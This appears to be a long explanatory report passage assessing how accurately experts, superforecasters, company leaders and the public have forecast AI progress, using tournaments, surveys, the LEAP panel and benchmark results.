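The experts did better, but their forecasts were still poor. On the Olympiad, a forecast of 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84 and one of 2.3% gets 0.95 (lower is better), while someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25. The four results in the table all depended on how fast AI models improved, so one wrong assumption could have spoiled every forecast. If the four events had been unrelated and each had a 10% chance, all four would happen together only once in 10,000 times.

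Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The experts did better on AI but worse on climate technology, which helps explain why they did no better overall. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, so their AI forecasts may have been more accurate partly because experts are generally optimistic about their own subject.

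Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems, because many questions concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly, and "no change" is a good forecast for both. It would have been a very poor forecast for MATH. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. A median cancels errors in opposite directions but can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, as with the AI benchmarks.

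Participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so the organisers couldn't use it, as they had hoped, to judge whose views on long-run dangers deserved more trust. A related test comes in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

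### Earlier contests

Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks before. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes on the forecasting platform Hypermind for predicting the best scores on several benchmarks over the next four years. The best system at the time scored about 7% on MATH. The forecasters' median for June 2022 was about 13%, and the actual score was about 50%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, but image classifiers' resistance to deliberately misleading pictures improved more slowly than they expected. The jump on MATH happened four months before forecasts closed in the 2022 tournament, so the participants could have known about it, but most still gave too little weight to the possibility of another large gain.

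A longer series of questions shows the same split between benchmarks and other measures. Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and by June 2023 the answers to 69 of the 111 questions were known. An Open Philanthropy analyst checked where each answer fell within the crowd's predicted range. If forecasts are unbiased, the answers should be spread evenly across the ranges, and over all 69 questions they were. But the crowd tended to underestimate benchmark results and overestimate computing power and the number of research papers.

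The two biases cancelled out in the total, so "no overall bias" is true but not very useful. The low results are poor evidence that people overrated AI, because some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. About 70% of the crowd's forecasts beat a forecast that spread probability evenly over the possible answers, which is weak for a contest with prize money.

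### What AI researchers expected, and when

AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 when machines would reach a list of milestones. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and covered 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. In June 2023 the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the answers with events and found the forecasts remarkably good. He counted six milestones that the researchers had expected too early and six too late. They had given AI even odds of writing a good high-school history essay by 2023, and he judged that it first did so that year.

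The 2022 survey used the same questions, but its forecasts were far less accurate. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the researchers' median forecast and none arrived later. Three had already happened before the survey. For example, a poker program beat top professionals in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT was a fairer test of the forecasts than problems that had already been solved, because it came out about three months after the survey ended. Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

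Alexander suspects that many respondents were judging how hard a problem sounded instead of predicting a date. They would answer "five to ten years" for a moderately hard problem, whenever they were asked. Their predicted dates would then have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas firm views about dates would have produced no change. The median milestone moved three years later. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because the moderately hard problems turned out to be about six years away.

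Alexander's scorecard has two weaknesses. Respondents to the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), were told to call a task feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to try, whereas Alexander had to wait for someone to do it. The researchers' worst early miss was the video game Angry Birds, which they were 90% sure AI would have mastered, but perhaps no well-funded laboratory has tried very hard at it. Alexander also graded in 2023, too early to say much about the milestones with distant dates. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 2066. The OpenAI model that refuted Erdős's 1946 conjecture in May 2026 probably reached that milestone forty years early.

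Small changes in a question's wording also change experts' answers a lot. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents in what year the chance of machines outperforming people at every task would reach a given level. They asked the other half how likely this was by a given year. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The gap would have been smaller if the researchers had held settled views.

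AI Impacts collected its latest survey answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the survey by the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. The organisers think staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at such venues. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2047 in the survey a year earlier. For the automation of every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098.

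One answer from that survey already looks badly wrong. The researchers' median date for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The estimate in the 2023 survey was 27 years, or about 2050, so this date moved later while the date for machines beating people at everything moved earlier. These changes are hard to reconcile. A machine better than every mathematician might still need years to solve a problem that none of them could, but more likely few respondents had thought about both questions together.

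On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem together, and that another model then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean.

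News reports differed in how far they accepted the claim. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) presents the problem as solved, while International Business Times pointed out that nobody independent had verified the proof and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. On 24 October, Todd still wrote only that AI "seems to have" solved the problem and that formal validation could take several years. He also wrote that AI had solved hundreds more important open problems by October, but this claim relies on OpenAI's account of its own results. As with the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

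If the proof stands, it came less than two years after the researchers answered, and their forecast of 2054 was about 28 years too late. If it fails, the forecast could still prove right on a strict reading that requires a Millennium-sized problem, though the Erdős result suggests that the researchers were much too cautious about long-standing problems in general. Todd did little better, having given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

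### The panel that forecasts every month

A survey taken every year or two can't show how people respond to a new release. The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025. Each month it collects new forecasts from AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and a sample of the public. Most questions specify a number and a date, so the forecasts can be checked against what happens. When the institute repeats a question, it can compare the same people's answers before and after several months of news.

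Some questions have no clear test, so the panellists themselves judge the outcome. For example, the institute asks how likely it is that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. People can easily misread the answers. According to a comment on the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report had presented one result as a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, which the institute later corrected. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. Someone could be nearly certain that 23% would say so and still think rapid progress very unlikely.

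Most of the first forecasts that could be checked were too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median expert expected.

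A reader's comment under the post makes this look less dramatic. The set contained 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers and a forecast of 14% meant about two. Before GPT-5.2, four models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI systems had already solved. A system that solves 5 of 15 problems could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The experts' forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the published score, but one lucky run on such a small test could have put it off by several years. Todd gives a higher figure for the benchmark, 53% by the end of 2025, which may come from a different model or set of problems.

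Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and his article compares several of its forecasts with what happened. The table combines his figures with those the institute has published.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Median expert 14%, Todd 23% | 33% (53% in Todd's figures) around the end of 2025 |
| Best FrontierMath score by end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 94% by September 2026 |
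| Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help by end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |

The largest error was on FrontierMath. Todd expected the best score to be 97% in 2030, but more than three years before then it was already 94%. Epoch AI corrected faulty problems in June 2026, which may explain part of the jump but can hardly account for a 62-point forecasting error.

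The time-horizon forecasts are the most useful for seeing how people reasoned, because they can be compared with a trend. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The longest 80% horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Doubling every 207 days, METR's long-run pace for 50% horizons, would bring it to 3.5 hours by the end of December. Doubling every 4.2 months, AISI's more recent estimate, would bring it to 6 hours. The experts forecast 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR posted 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

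The panel was even more cautious about later years. Asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. The older, slower trend reaches that point in September 2027, and the newer, faster one in February 2027. So the typical panellist expected progress to be slower than either trend. That could still happen, but METR's data showed no sign of such a slowdown at the time.

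On this question, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of the 2022 tournament. Assuming AGI arrives this century, their median date for it was also earlier, 2047 compared with the experts' 2050. The superforecasters seem to have learned more from the surprises than the experts did. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

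Panellists did not underestimate everything. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there hasn't been one. Some revenue forecasts may also turn out too high, rather than too low. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 now looks too high to him.

### What company leaders promised

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months, superforecasters most of all, while the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that when a leader said something would happen in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well. However, his own forecasts were among those he judged, and he chose the questions and scored the informal ones himself. Progress was also unusually fast in the 18 months he examined. Executives would have scored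 much worse in a similar exercise covering the years of robotaxi promises.

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. He didn't say how anyone would measure this. Few firms could have pointed to such a change by December, when people were using AI for only 5.7% of work tasks. By April 2026, though, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity" and that Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year. Altman was a few months early about software, but it is hard to say that he was right about most other office work, even later.

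Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September, the share across the software industry was nowhere near that. It may have reached 90% much sooner inside an AI company, and Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or whether a line that a programmer rewrites still counts. Applying Todd's rule moves the deadline to between September 2025 and September 2026, but it still isn't clear how to judge whether the forecast came true.

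The strongest evidence for listening to the industry is a forecast by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In July 2025 he predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that AI researchers thought was decades away, and Todd counts him among the few people who expected it. One correct forecast from one executive is weak evidence, since many executives made many forecasts that year.

Their longer forecasts can't be checked yet. When *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) came out in April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Nobody has shown that Todd's multiplier of one to three applies to forecasts that long. If it did, AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2040, which overlaps with the range that many LEAP experts give (they put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier).

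### Forecasters who publish their own scores

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. Many readers took the title as a prediction, so in November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later. The median can be later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, but spread the remaining 80% so widely that the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50% until 2030.

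How accurate the scenario seemed has depended on when people assessed it. In late December 2025 the team moved its dates later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. He now expected the key milestones around 2030. Three months later he and his colleagues moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an AI system that a company would rather keep than all of its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates only slightly earlier. Todd, citing that update, says that events had moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest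 AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect AI systems that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

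Good forecasters change their minds when the evidence changes, so frequent revisions don't count against them, but being this surprised does. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave a speed-up this large by November less than a 4% chance. Those models were badly overconfident if METR is right, and the new dates may be wrong if it isn't. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3-fold, in which case AI's share would be only about 1.2-fold. The team rushed the update out and warned of possible modelling errors, so it has the weaknesses of any early judgement. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi approves of the direction of the revisions but thinks most of the people now changing their dates should have done so months before, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same pace all along. He also worries that some are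 going too far.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 whose deadlines have passed, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half. The report's editors grade the predictions themselves, but they print a reason for every verdict and don't change the original wording.

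A hit rate near 50% is hard to interpret by itself. The editors deliberately choose unlikely events, such as a particular merger collapsing, so they would score higher by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. They also don't attach probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. The breakdown by subject is more helpful. For the predictions from 2018 to 2024, they scored 75% on what companies would build and sell and 63% on research, but only 44% on hardware and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. The investment and geopolitics scores are based on four predictions each. Many predictions missed because they were early. In 2023, for example, the editors predicted that someone would spend over a billion dollars on training a single model within a year. This happened, but it took longer.

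Sceptics have published fewer predictions that anyone can score. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is an exception. On 1 January 2018 he posted dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and he has reviewed them every New Year since. Many say that something will happen "not before" a certain year. That is a fair kind of prediction, but it can fail only if technology moves faster than he expected, so every year in which nothing happens counts in his favour. Marcus has more often dismissed other people's forecasts. He called *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent, and Schmidt's forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy", according to Todd. His verdict on Schmidt's forecast now looks wrong. His verdict on *AI 2027* is harder to grade, because a scenario can be right about the pace of progress and wrong about where it leads.

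### Why most forecasts were too slow

One explanation is that forecasters expected the recent burst of progress to fade. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old pace and the new one. LEAP's time-horizon forecasts fit this explanation too, since they match the older trend almost exactly. Expecting a slowdown was reasonable, because short bursts often do fade. But that can't explain the errors of 2021 and 2022, which people made before the faster trend began. Todd says he also read benchmark scores as percentages instead of odds, so small early gains looked trivial to him. That mistake could have contributed to the errors in all of these years.

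Superforecasters have a further disadvantage with AI because they earned their reputations on world events, where betting on the status quo usually works. Most governments survive the year, and most threatened wars don't start. The same habit would produce roughly the results of the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters were less accurate on AI than the experts, more accurate on climate technology and about as accurate overall. The habit doesn't seem to be permanent, given how much the LEAP superforecasters have since changed their minds.

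AI researchers have the opposite problem of knowing one part of the field very well. Alexander points out that many of those who answered the early surveys had built a vision program or helped robot arms to assemble cars, and may never have considered when a machine would write a novel. This would explain why their answers changed with the wording of the questions and why they missed milestones AI had already reached. But the experts on LEAP follow the whole field and still expected too little progress, so narrow specialism is only part of the explanation. Another part is the reasonable but mistaken belief, which Todd had held, that answering hard questions with known solutions, as in FrontierMath, was much easier for a model than having a new idea.

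Incentives probably matter most for company leaders, who gain investors and recruits if people believe their products will soon transform the world. They also see unreleased models months before anyone else, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a bold forecast comes from inside knowledge or salesmanship. Even the person making it may find it hard to tell. Professors have less money at stake, but an embarrassing prediction can damage their reputations, and almost anyone can safely predict that something is thirty years away.

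### Whose forecast to use for which question

For a benchmark score or time horizon within the next year or so, the trend deserves the most weight, preferably expressed in log-odds or doublings. Forecasting below the trend requires an argument for a slowdown, and in these records such arguments have usually been wrong. Where there is no trend to extend, the median forecast of a group of AI experts is a better starting point than any single expert's. Superforecasters had earned less weight than experts on such questions in 2022, but evidence from spring 2026 suggests that the two groups now deserve about equal weight.

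Company leaders' forecasts of what their own products will do within a year are useful, once someone has defined what would count as a correct forecast. Doubling the time they give is a sensible correction, and it falls in the middle of Todd's range. Company leaders have not earned the same trust on how quickly the rest of the economy will change. The cautious majority of forecasters has been right about that so far, although two or three years is a short record for an effect that may take decades.

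Knowledge of AI seems to help little in predicting whether a particular deal will close or a government will act by a certain date. The State of AI Report's editors know the industry well, but their predictions about investment and geopolitics were their least accurate. Superforecasters built their reputation on questions more like these, so their habit of expecting no change is an advantage again.

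Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, because it hasn't yet arrived by any agreed test. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions did not correlate with their views on long-term ones. The researchers' answers differ by 56 years depending on whether the question mentions tasks or occupations. For planning, a range that covers several groups' forecasts would be better than the median from whichever group seems most impressive this year.

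## Why the public and experts expect different things

Members of the public answer many of the same questions as the experts and superforecasters on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. They usually expect AI to improve and spread more slowly than the experts do, and in other surveys they also worry about it more. A common explanation is that most people have tried only free or outdated models. That may explain part of the gap, but the gap also appears for driverless taxis, which people don't judge by using a chatbot. The amateurs whose verdicts circulate after a release are a third group, because they reach readers by attracting attention.

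### How large the gap is

The first four rows of the table come from Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which covers the panel's first three surveys. The last two come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey in April and May 2026. All the forecasts are medians, and the latest figures for work hours and FrontierMath are Todd's.

| Question | Public | Experts | Latest figure |
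| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 10% | 18% | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 12% | 20% | 0.27% in late 2024 |
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 50% | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Share of new US drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 15% | 25% | Open |
| Longest software task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
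| Year a model completes eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | Open in May 2026 |

Murphy and colleagues compared the public with experts on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts and more in 21%, with no detectable difference in the rest. The 68 forecasts cover several dates and confidence levels for only 14 questions, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence.

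The two groups also overlap a lot. To measure this, Murphy and colleagues used Cliff's delta, which compares every expert with every member of the public:

delta = share of pairs in which the expert's number is higher − share in which it is lower

Knowing whether someone is an expert or a member of the public doesn't tell you much about their forecast. The average delta was 0.16, which means that if you pair an expert with a member of the public, the expert expects more progress in 58 pairs out of 100, leaving ties aside. On driverless trips, the middle half of the public gave central forecasts between 5% and 29%, and the middle half of the experts between 10% and 40%.

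For the economy as a whole, the gap nearly disappears. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and estimated how likely each was. The public gave moderate or rapid progress a 59% chance, and the economists gave it 61%. For the rapid scenario alone, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, the public's estimate was 18% and the economists' was 14%. The public's median forecast for annual economic growth up to 2030 was 2.4%, and the economists' was 2.5%.

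The economists expected a larger effect on work than the public did. About 62.6% of American adults had a job or were looking for one in early 2025. The median economist expected this share to fall to 58.3% by 2050, partly because the population is ageing, while the median member of the public expected 60%.

That seems to contradict the best-known survey on the subject, Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, 64% of American adults said AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. But Pew didn't ask how many fewer, so someone who expects a slight fall in employment and someone who expects mass unemployment would give the same answer.

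Most of Pew's questions were about whether AI will be good for people, not how fast it will advance. Only 17% of the public expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts, and 24% of the public expected to benefit personally, compared with 76% of the experts. Someone can expect very fast progress and dread it, so these answers don't show that the public underestimates AI. The experts also have careers in AI, so the fact that they expect to benefit from it is little evidence of how well they judge it. Among the experts, 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected a positive effect on the country. The public and the experts agreed on some subjects. Only about one in ten of each expected AI to be good for elections, and just over half of each wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

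People who agree about what will happen can still disagree about what to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the paper by Karger and colleagues, reports that 57% of the public and 14% of the economists supported a government job guarantee.

### Who the "public" is in these surveys

The members of the public on LEAP are not typical Americans. The institute chose most of them because they had been especially engaged in its earlier studies that required several weeks of effort. It invited about 2,600 of them through CloudResearch Connect, an online platform for paid research participants. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people who had not studied beyond high school. About 1,400 people took part, and Murphy and colleagues weighted their answers to match the population on age, gender, race, income, education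 and party.

Weighting can't correct for an unusual interest in forecasting or technology. Pew recruits its participants by sampling home addresses at random, so its results offer a rough check. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 17% in Pew's. The experts in the two surveys gave almost the same answer (57.5% and 56%). The surveys were about 20 months apart and may have worded the options differently, but LEAP's public participants probably like AI more than most Americans do. If people who like AI also expect faster progress from it, the gap between experts and the public is wider than the table shows.

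The volunteers in the study by Karger and colleagues were probably even less typical. Of 1,395 people invited, 401 completed the survey, which took participants eight hours on average and paid $30 or $40. People willing to spend that long forecasting productivity growth for that amount may think more like economists than most people do.

Careless answers don't seem to explain the gap on LEAP. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from other studies for some members of the public, and checked whether the more accurate ones expected more or less from AI. The rank correlations ranged from −0.2 to 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. On driverless trips and AI-discovered drugs, the less accurate people tended to expect more progress, so removing them would slightly widen the gap with the experts. On AI investment and using AI for companionship, the more accurate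 people expected more.

The public may still be more overconfident as a group. Murphy and colleagues divided the spread of forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central forecasts

The uncertainty people expressed about their own forecasts made up 49% of the total uncertainty among experts but 37% among the public. On driverless trips, the typical member of the public gave a middle range of 5% to 20% and the typical expert gave 8% to 35%, so the top of each range was roughly four times the bottom. But members of the public disagreed more with one another, relative to the size of their forecasts. When people disagree more without widening their ranges to match, more of those ranges will miss the answer.

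### What might explain the gap

People who use old models see much weaker AI. Someone still using OpenAI's o3 at the end of 2025 was judging AI by a model whose time horizon was less than two-fifths that of Claude Opus 4.5, which was released seven months after o3. Many people weren't knowingly using any model. Murphy and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than half of Americans said they used AI products, although 99% used something containing AI every week, such as a navigation app or a streaming service.

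However, the pattern of the forecasts suggests that access to models is not the main cause. In the first four rows of the table, the public's forecast is between just over half and two-thirds of the experts', whether the subject is mathematics, office work, taxis or medicine. Using a paid chatbot would hardly help anyone predict how soon driverless taxis will spread. Access could matter more for mathematics, where the odds implied by the experts' FrontierMath forecast are three times those implied by the public's. For the other three subjects, the experts' odds are about twice the public's.

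Limited evidence counts against another explanation, that experts expect faster progress because they use coding tools and agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own), which the public rarely sees. If that were the reason, computer scientists and people working in the AI industry should expect faster progress than economists and policy researchers do. Murphy and colleagues found hardly any such difference. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert (7.8%) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This result is only suggestive, because each group was small and an economist who studies AI may well use agents every day.

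Unfamiliarity with benchmarks can't fully explain the difference either, because LEAP gives all participants a description of each benchmark and its past results. Before forecasting FrontierMath, participants read that its problems usually take expert mathematicians hours or days and that the best model had solved 19%. Even so, only 6% of the public expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030, compared with 23% of the experts. Familiarity could still matter, though, because reading a paragraph about one benchmark isn't the same as having watched models reach top scores on several others.

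The public and experts made similar forecasts of models' time horizon at the end of 2026, at 3 and 3.4 hours. But the public expected models to manage eight-hour tasks in 2037, seven years later than the experts did. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, which could produce a pattern like this, but not one this extreme. The public expected the time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3 hours by the end of the year. Even if it kept growing by only the same number of hours each month, it would reach eight hours in spring 2029.

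The experts' answers have the same problem to a lesser degree. A straight line through their forecast for 2026 reaches eight hours in autumn 2028, but they said 2030. Medians can combine different people's views, so it's possible that no individual participant was inconsistent. But many participants may have expected a sharp slowdown, or may have judged the second question by how hard an eight-hour task sounded, as Alexander suspects AI researchers did in earlier surveys.

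People who learn about AI from the news mostly hear about launches, scandals and warnings, but these stories don't seem to determine what they expect. In spring 2026, reports about Claude Mythos Preview were alarming many readers, yet the public's average rating of how important AI will be by 2040 had risen by only 0.07 on a ten-point scale since summer 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That was about a third of the experts' rise and less than a fifth of the superforecasters'. The news could still have influenced people if alarming and dismissive stories cancelled each other out.

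People who use AI for everyday tasks may also miss improvements, because older models already do most of those tasks well. Suppose Larch's predecessor handled 97% of ordinary requests correctly and Larch handles 99%. Someone who makes ten requests a week would see a mistake about every three weeks with the old model and every ten weeks with Larch, and could easily miss the difference. Larch might also have raised the success rate on a day-long reconciliation of accounts from 10% to 60%, but only people who give it such work would find out. Missed improvements would help explain why the public's views changed so little, but so would doubt that the improvements will last. Researchers could test the first explanation directly by giving a random half of a public sample a current agent for a month and then asking both halves for forecasts.

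Some of the experts, like the AGI researchers in Armstrong's data, may have entered the field because they already expected a lot from AI. But the superforecasters, few of whom specialise in AI, were statistically indistinguishable from the experts on 69% of the forecasts that Murphy and colleagues compared. They also spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the experts and 29 for the public, so both profession and time spent on research may matter. The gap seems to reflect a general difference in how fast people expect the world to change more than a difference in which chatbot they use.

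### When laypeople might be the better judges

The case for trusting the public is strongest on adoption, which depends largely on what ordinary people choose to do. Passengers know whether they would get into a driverless taxi, while an engineer may know only that it can complete the journey. In Pew's survey, 51% of the public said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. Someone surrounded by enthusiastic colleagues could easily underestimate that reluctance. The superforecasters' median for driverless trips in 2030 was 8%, closer to the public's 12% than to the experts' 20%. Forecasters have also been too optimistic about driverless cars before.

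The same argument applies to whether a product is useful. A bookkeeper who knows nothing about AI can tell whether the accounts Larch prepares need so much checking that it would be quicker to do them herself. Her judgement is good evidence of how useful Larch is in her office, but not of what the next model will do.

But people don't always know what they use or what they will want. The gap between how many people say they use AI products and how many use something containing AI shows how unreliable self-reports can be. Many of the people who made ChatGPT popular within two months had probably never thought of wanting a chatbot. Knowing what you want also doesn't tell you what everyone else will do, or what employers will require.

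The public's forecast that AI will assist 10% of work hours by the end of 2030 looks rather low so far. The share was about 4.1% in November 2024 and, on Todd's figures, 5.7% by the end of 2025. For the forecast to be right, the share would have to grow by less than a percentage point a year, which is slower than it seems to have grown in 2025. The 4.1% figure is uncertain, though, because it is the midpoint of an estimate running from 1.6% to 6.6%. LEAP also showed both groups a baseline of 2%, from an earlier version of the same research, which may have lowered their forecasts.

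Results have already passed the public's median forecast on two of the questions in the table, both about capability. On FrontierMath, the 94% score is far above both groups' forecasts but closer to the experts' 75%. The official result may differ, because LEAP's rules call for the original problems, which Epoch AI has since corrected. But the public's forecast would be closer only if the score on the original problems were below 62.5%. On time horizons, METR's result in May had already passed the public's forecast for the end of the year, but not the experts'.

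These results favour the experts on what AI can do, but they don't test the argument about adoption. The forecasts for 2027 will be a better test once that year's figures are available. The public is usually less optimistic than the experts, but it expects AI-discovered drugs to make up 2.5% of new drug sales in 2027, compared with the experts' 1.6%.

### The amateurs people hear from

The average layperson in these surveys has fairly moderate views. In the study by Karger and colleagues, the public gave slow progress a 41% chance, moderate progress 41% and rapid progress 18%. Someone who reads about AI on social media could get a very different impression, because people share surprising or infuriating posts more readily than sensible ones.

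An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. In the week of Larch's release, 10,000 people each post one verdict on a site. Their opinions are perfectly balanced, and half of them found Larch about as good as they expected. The site promotes posts that get a strong reaction, so an extreme verdict has a 20% chance of reaching the main feed, compared with 1% for a mild verdict and 0.2% for one saying Larch was about as good as expected.

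| Verdict on Larch | People who post it | Chance of reaching the feed | Posts in the feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It's useless" | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| "A bit disappointing" | 2,200 | 1% | 22 |
| "About what I expected" | 5,000 | 0.2% | 10 |
| "A bit better than I expected" | 2,200 | 1% | 22 |
| "It changes everything" | 300 | 20% | 60 |

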